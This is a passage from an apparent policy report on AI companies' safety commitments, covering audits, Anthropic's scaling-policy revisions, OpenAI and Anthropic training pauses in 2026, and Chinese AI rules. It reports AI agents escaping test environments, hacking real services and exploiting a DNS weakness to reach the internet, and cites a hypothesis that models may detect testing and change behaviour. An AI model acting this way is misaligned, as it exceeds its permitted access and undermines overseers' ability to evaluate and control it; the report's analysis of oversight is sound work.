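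In most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". Some measure risk against what competitors are doing, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

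The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest audit and the only one that grades several Chinese companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. An A is worth 4 points and an F zero.

| Company | Country | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Seoul framework |
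|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | Published |
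| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | Signed, not published |

Anthropic's score is equivalent to a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The four highest scores all belong to American companies, but xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. The December figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Some of the change since then may be because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer.

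The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come much closer to the American leaders when reviewers can look at the product rather than rely on the company's documents. For sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D. For current harms, which include safety incidents and the results of independent tests of how models behave, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and the two Chinese companies got a C-. Meta and xAI did worse on current harms than the two Chinese companies.

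The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer. It warned that American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often face draft laws and official standards, and that it isn't obvious which kind of rule companies are more likely to follow. Many Chinese developers also signed a set of domestic industry commitments in 2024, which the White House and Seoul audits do not cover. The reviewers still were not impressed by companies that left safety to the state, and one described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks.

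The index's reviewers judged each company against their own standards of good practice, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without having broken its word. DeepSeek's failing grade is evidence about how safe its practices are and how much it discloses, but only weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise.

The institute also organized a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed it. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement, but no corporate leaders at the American companies did. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Z.ai and the four highest-scoring American companies answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

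### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Audits can miss important promises that are not on their lists. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control superintelligence. The company said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work. Researchers need a lot of computing power to run experiments on big models, so this was much more concrete than most safety commitments.

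Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

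OpenAI first explained that it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups. When several senators asked that July whether it would honour the promise, OpenAI replied that the 20 per cent had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement introduced the 20 per cent and the new team in the same sentence, and the team's leaders evidently expected more than they got. In its reply, OpenAI did not say how much computing power safety work had received.

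OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, so the promised amount would shrink relative to its total as it acquired more. If its computing power grew tenfold in that period, 20 per cent of the original amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it did not say how much computing power it had or what counted as safety work.

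OpenAI's computing promise was not one of the eight White House commitments, so the company could rank first in Wang and colleagues' audit, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, even though it closed the team that year. OpenAI's progress report on its voluntary commitments in February 2025 covered those made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which did not include the computing promise either (OpenAI, 2025).

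### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its promise about weapons under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed things Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated international norms.

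Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex world. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

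Google openly withdrew its pledge once keeping it had become more expensive, and journalists reported the change the same day. As far as anyone knows, the company had not secretly broken the pledge before then. The staff who had forced the company to act in 2018 did not stop the withdrawal.

Between 2024 and 2026, Google's competitors OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also reversed earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract in 2026 when the government demanded unrestricted use of its models. This is one of the few cases in which an AI company has kept a commitment at a clear and immediate cost.

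Even so, Anthropic cannot always see whether its customers respect those limits. When an interviewer asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's model. But he said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

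American officials have accused leading Chinese AI companies of helping China's military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. The audits do not identify any Chinese pledge comparable to Google's, so they cannot show whether a Chinese company would have kept one longer than Google did.

### Companies that write and mark their own tests

These audits depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. Reviewers therefore tend to reward openness, which favours leading American companies over Chinese companies that report mostly to their regulators.

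Openness can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that staff had been using the model widely for some time before the testers finished, and the reviewers criticized the delay. Companies that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse. Reviewers also marked down several American companies over complaints that they had punished employees who criticized them, while some reviewers pointed out that nobody had reported such incidents at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Since complaints surface less easily in China, the lack of reports there is weak evidence of good conduct.

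A larger problem is that an AI company usually decides which dangers count, sets the limits, runs the tests and judges the results. DuPont also judged the evidence on its own pledge, but independent scientists could measure the ozone layer. Few outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that developers pay some outside testers, including those used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Stelling and colleagues' study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

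*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that publishing more information may not be enough to oversee the most capable AI systems. It compares six ways of governing AI, from the rules on software that advises American judges about sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The makers of the sentencing software keep its formula secret, so a court could fix much of the problem by ordering them to publish it. Rost argues, however, that the most capable systems may recognize that they are being tested and change their behaviour, or may take part in the process that is supposed to govern them. An audit that relies on those tests would then repeat their errors, even if the company reported the results honestly.

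Rost presents this as a hypothesis because a single analyst rated all six cases. Rost left out China because a fair assessment would have required reading its regulations in Chinese. The voluntary commitments also had the weakest institutional design of the six, so they may be hard to check either because the models are so capable or because the companies wrote them that way. If the problem is how the commitments were written, a law requiring independent tests would help a great deal. If the problem is the models' capability, even inspectors with full access to a model's weights and training records might not be able to tell whether a company had kept its promise, and officials testing models in China would face the same difficulty.

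## Company pledges to pause or slow AI development

Most of the promises that auditors have scored, such as publishing a safety framework, are easy to keep. A promise to stop training is much harder to keep, because rivals can overtake a company while it waits. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work, mainly because their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked real computer systems.

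### The 2023 pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where scaling means building larger and more capable models. In the second version, a year later, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the list of changes at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

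This promise of restraint applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did. Anthropic also set fairly definite triggers by naming abilities that would require new safeguards, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But it spelled out only the lower levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what future models could do. The promise was therefore vaguest at the levels where Anthropic would probably have to give up the most to keep it.

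In May 2025, Anthropic kept the first part of its pledge to come due by activating the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision in its public log of policy changes. It also disclosed in the log that it had finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds.

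### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to one of the policy's next thresholds, a model that could fully do the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain how such a model might pursue harmful goals and what the company had done to prevent this. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

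Anthropic's old policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 removed that requirement. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself from a stricter set that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its pledge, it explained that several assumptions behind the old one had failed. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use the results to persuade rivals and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it still could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the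 studies finished. The US government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest levels. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organization, judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, because that would go against the spirit of the policy.

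Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself, though it stresses that these are not hard commitments. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review any report that both covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

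By 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Goals met so quickly were probably within easy reach when the company set them, so meeting them reveals little about how it would treat an expensive promise.

The new policy also covers cases where Anthropic goes ahead with a model despite a high overall risk, on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic would have to publish a comparison with those competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticize, but the policy also makes competition a formal factor in safety decisions.

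Anthropic kept some promises to delay, which it moved to an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
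| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained catastrophic risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead to give up and no group of careful rivals to match, so the appendix would not require it to wait. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the industry is usually in this situation.

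Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. This is not a promise to pause, since any company may stop its own work. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's descriptions of these changes do not mention restoring the old duty to pause.

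### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the February change as a rollback. Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of its rivals' actions, but withdrew the promise because of what they might do. The timing also supports the critics, since Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the next threshold.

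Anthropic defends itself by saying it acted openly and early. It published its reasons, it had always called the policy a living document, and by its own account no model had yet reached the levels whose requirements it could not meet. On a strict reading, Anthropic did not break the promise, because the conditions for pausing had not arisen. But a promise is a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and another senior employee propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. All of them are part of the company's own structure, so no outsider can veto a change.

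The other defence is that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe. Gan's model of competing laboratories gives some reason to doubt this, because the danger in the model falls somewhat even when only one laboratory slows down. However, the laboratories in that model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument could still be right if the company is much more careful than those that would overtake it, but outsiders would find that hard to check, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

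The pledge closely fits the pattern of time inconsistency, because Anthropic received much of the benefit early, while the greatest costs would come later, at levels it had not yet defined. Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

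The original plan also relied on governments to help with safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic had hoped that the dangers would be clear enough to prompt this help by the time its models reached the higher levels. The pledge substituted for a law, as the European carmakers' agreement on emissions did, but Anthropic dropped it when legislators in Washington had still done little.

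### Calls to slow down, and the first pauses

By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for a collective version of the pledge it had given up. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to help build the systems that would make a slowdown credible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, but neither company promised to slow its own development.

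In July, nearly 1,400 employees supported the same cause by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement called for action across the whole field, so it did not bind them or their employers to anything.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own after searching the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. Claude models had reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to a public library of code because an outside testing partner had set up its network wrongly. The two companies affected did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

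On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had set that level in advance in its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from 2023. Of the pauses that year, this one came closest to carrying out an earlier promise, but because OpenAI gave both reasons together, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework alone would have led to the pause.

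For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. Many research projects involving Astra or hacking also remained on hold until they could meet tougher security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

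The pause does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's business much. By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Anthropic at first distinguished itself from its rival, maintaining that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, and had also halted outside hacking tests of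 those models and, briefly, its own tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

When Anthropic contrasted itself with OpenAI, it was probably still holding back some training or had only just resumed it, but its rivals and the public had no way of knowing. A company that wants its restraint to lead others to slow down has to let them see it, and Anthropic revealed its own only afterwards.

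### September's essay and OpenAI's second pause

On 11 September reports emerged that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He had changed his mind by 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them.

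Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone could not expect to keep that advantage.

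Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators, and the heads of rival companies who endorsed the essay, including Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, made no commitments.

OpenAI soon had to pause training again, this time because an AI agent had escaped a closed test environment. On 20 September, the agent, which was still in training, was looking for information when it found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses. It used this weakness to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later and intervened. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

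OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and testing of its newest models and had stopped using them internally to operate other software. ChatGPT and the services it sells to other companies continued. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more safeguards. The pause lasted until 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, so OpenAI had a political reason to look careful. Still, delaying a product is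 a bigger sacrifice than endorsing an essay, and the researchers' role is some evidence that staff can push a company towards caution.

OpenAI had said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". As with DuPont's promise about ozone, the company itself would decide when it had met the condition. An outsider could not have known whether OpenAI restarted because the new safeguards worked or because waiting had become too expensive.

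### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary.

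Anthropic therefore chose to delay without being forced to by an earlier promise or an accident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, a full six-week delay could use up half its lead.

The actual sacrifice is harder to judge. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke someone inside to expose it. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic would lose less by waiting.

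Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. It comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but it illustrates that a company can halt one stage of its work for six weeks without slowing overall progress by nearly as much.

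Anthropic also made a new promise to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes later models more capable. The aim is to slow the process by which AI systems build better ones. Lifland estimated that the wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

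Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Anthropic was therefore asking for a common rule at least four times as strict as the one it adopted alone. It called its own rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition discourages restraint.

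Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind these steps. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, because job candidates and customers reward good practices and competitors then copy them. Mowshowitz accepted that this happens, but thought even Anthropic's standards were far too low and pointed out that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop more powerful AI faster. The 2023 pledge supports both views. Rivals copied the idea of a safety framework, but competition also led Anthropic to withdraw the most burdensome part of its pledge.

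### The limits of acting alone

The companies' actions in 2026 differed in what prompted them and in how much they stopped:

| Action | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pause | AI agents' unauthorized actions | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's first pause | Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held back for longer |
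| OpenAI's second pause | AI agent reaching the internet | Training and testing of the newest models | 11 days |
| Anthropic's winter delay | Company's own decision | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Promise made in advance | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

In the earlier worked example, the penalty was too small to make a company acting alone keep its promise. Anthropic's experience with the 2023 pledge suggests that the example still overstated the penalty, because a company can also withdraw its promise openly and probably face a much smaller one. By September, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the commercial race, so any customers or investors it lost over the change had not put it behind its competitors.

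OpenAI's two pauses are consistent with this reasoning, even though it didn't wait for its rivals to stop. The pauses were short, and losing 11 days to a competitor several months behind would not change who was ahead, so OpenAI had little to gain by carrying on. The escapes had also made carrying on riskier, because another one could have led to lawsuits, resignations and new regulation. For a few weeks, the accidents created pressure to pause that would otherwise have had to come from the law or an inspector.

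Accidents are a poor substitute for enforcement, however. A company that waits for one will be too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. The pressure an accident creates also fades over time, whereas in Gan's model, laboratories would have to go slowly for years to reduce the risk substantially. Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI did in 2026 shows that a company would hold back for that long while its rivals kept going.

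### Pausing only with China

On 6 December Amodei made restraint more conditional, writing that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

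Amodei doubted that an agreed halt would last and thought a slowdown more realistic, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). In his account, democracies would regulate their own companies while restricting China's access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies can use to train their own. China might limit AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

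In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did. The February policy made most delays depend on the state of the competition, and by December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was opposing any pause that did not include China. Each new condition made a pause less likely and easier for the company to support. The December position also depends on governments, because Anthropic cannot negotiate with the Chinese government or send inspectors to Chinese laboratories. Even if every American company accepted Amodei's terms, they would pause only if the U.S. government believed a Chinese promise to do the same.

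## China's AI rules and safety pledges

Amodei's terms for a pause raise the question of whether Washington could believe a Chinese promise to stop. China's AI regulations, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and detailed in the world, provide plenty of evidence about what Beijing can make AI companies do. But most of these regulations concern what AI tells or shows the public. On catastrophic risks, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, Chinese companies and institutions have mostly made voluntary promises.

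### Approval before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and show that it meets a safety standard. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the version of the standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks. The list begins with violations of the Communist Party's "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month.

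Under the February 2024 version of the standard, a company must put at least 1,000 of its questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics.

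The regulator can keep a product off the market until it is satisfied. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the regulator approved a first group of chatbots. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. It lists only successful applications, so outsiders cannot work out how many it turned down.

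Other rules apply after release. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules for companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners. The drafts required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user talked of suicide.

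Rules for AI agents are at an earlier stage. Agents were the theme of the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where officials used careful language that companies would interpret as guidance, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026).

The clearest enforcement figures come from a campaign against AI misuse that the regulator began in April 2025. By June, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, removing over 960,000 pieces of content and penalizing about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included apps that make fake nude pictures and services that had skipped registration. The regulator counted its own successes, as local officials did in the steel campaign, and did not estimate how many offenders it missed.

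Anyone can check one result of the rules by questioning the chatbots, without relying on the regulator. The China Media Project asked Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model named some but also praised official policy.

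The researchers accessed DeepSeek's model through an outside service, OpenRouter, so the political limits seem to be part of the model and not only a filter on DeepSeek's own website. The test was small, with a few questions put to three models, but the result is what one would expect if Chinese companies took the political requirements seriously.

### Gaps in the rules

China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in September 2026 was still in training. The measures would not have required a Chinese laboratory to file a similar agent, however dangerous it was.

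Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that models must pass safety and content reviews before release, but that the rules do not cover later changes. A company could therefore get approval for one version and then train it to do more. Monthly updates to the test questions help catch new kinds of forbidden content, but they are a poor way to find new abilities.

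This gap is wider for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals, and neither the developer nor the regulator can recall it. Closing this gap would conflict with Chinese policy, since Xi Jinping urged countries at the July conference to embrace open-source AI. Hajdari also reported that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on making their models more capable.

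The standard does little to address catastrophic risks. Its 2024 version named long-term dangers for companies to watch for, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, along with misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. But the approval tests covered only the 31 listed risks, so a company could pass without checking for these dangers.

### The companies' promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). According to a summary of the document, they promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, which is an industry group, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),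 a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared Chinese companies' AI safety commitments with the Seoul commitments and found some identical wording. Both include testing for severe threats and reporting what models can and cannot do. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies did not promise to define risks they would never accept or to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached that level of risk. Singer suggests that such limits might have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show support for AI.

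The 17 companies therefore promised to look for dangers without promising to stop if they found any. A company could find that its model helps people make nerve gas, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its promise to test.

The signatories may also mean something different by safety. Ten of them helped write the regulator's standard, and the China Media Project argues that they probably use the standard's meaning of the word in their own commitments. "Testing for safety" would then largely mean checking that a chatbot respects the party's political limits. Singer puts more weight on the commitments' similarity to the Seoul text. The wording is broad enough for both readings, so the companies' published tests are better evidence than the text.

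Evidence of what the companies did next is thin and disputed. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions, issued a slightly expanded version of the pledges, with more on international cooperation and frontier risks. In it, CnAISDA called self-discipline "a critical foundation for gaining the trust of the international community", which suggests that it was partly meant for foreign readers. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

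A commenter on their article called this highly misleading. The commenter said that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies were not yet due to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that July how they had carried out the original commitments. If so, DeepSeek's absence does not suggest that it had withdrawn. But the disclosures would still be the companies' own accounts, with the same weakness as American companies' reports about themselves.

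Chinese commitments may lead to law more often than Western ones do. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes partly to an industry pledge that CAICT officials helped create in 2019 and 2020. The European carmakers' pledge, in contrast, held off a law. The ministry behind the 2024 commitments could similarly turn them into requirements, but had not done so two years later.

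### State frameworks and a state laboratory's tests

Chinese official documents discuss catastrophic dangers more directly than the companies' commitments do. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first included the possibility that AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The second put more emphasis on loss of control and the risks of open models. Both versions are guidance and are not legally binding.

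The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. The two organizations then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, self-copying and strategic deception. Elmgren et al. note that the laboratory used testing software written by Britain's AI Security Institute.

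None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The tested models date from mid-2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results show that Chinese researchers can carry out the tests a pause pledge would need, but the laboratory has no power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

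CnAISDA does not have that power either. Its founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad and imposes no binding safety requirements on developers at home. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own.

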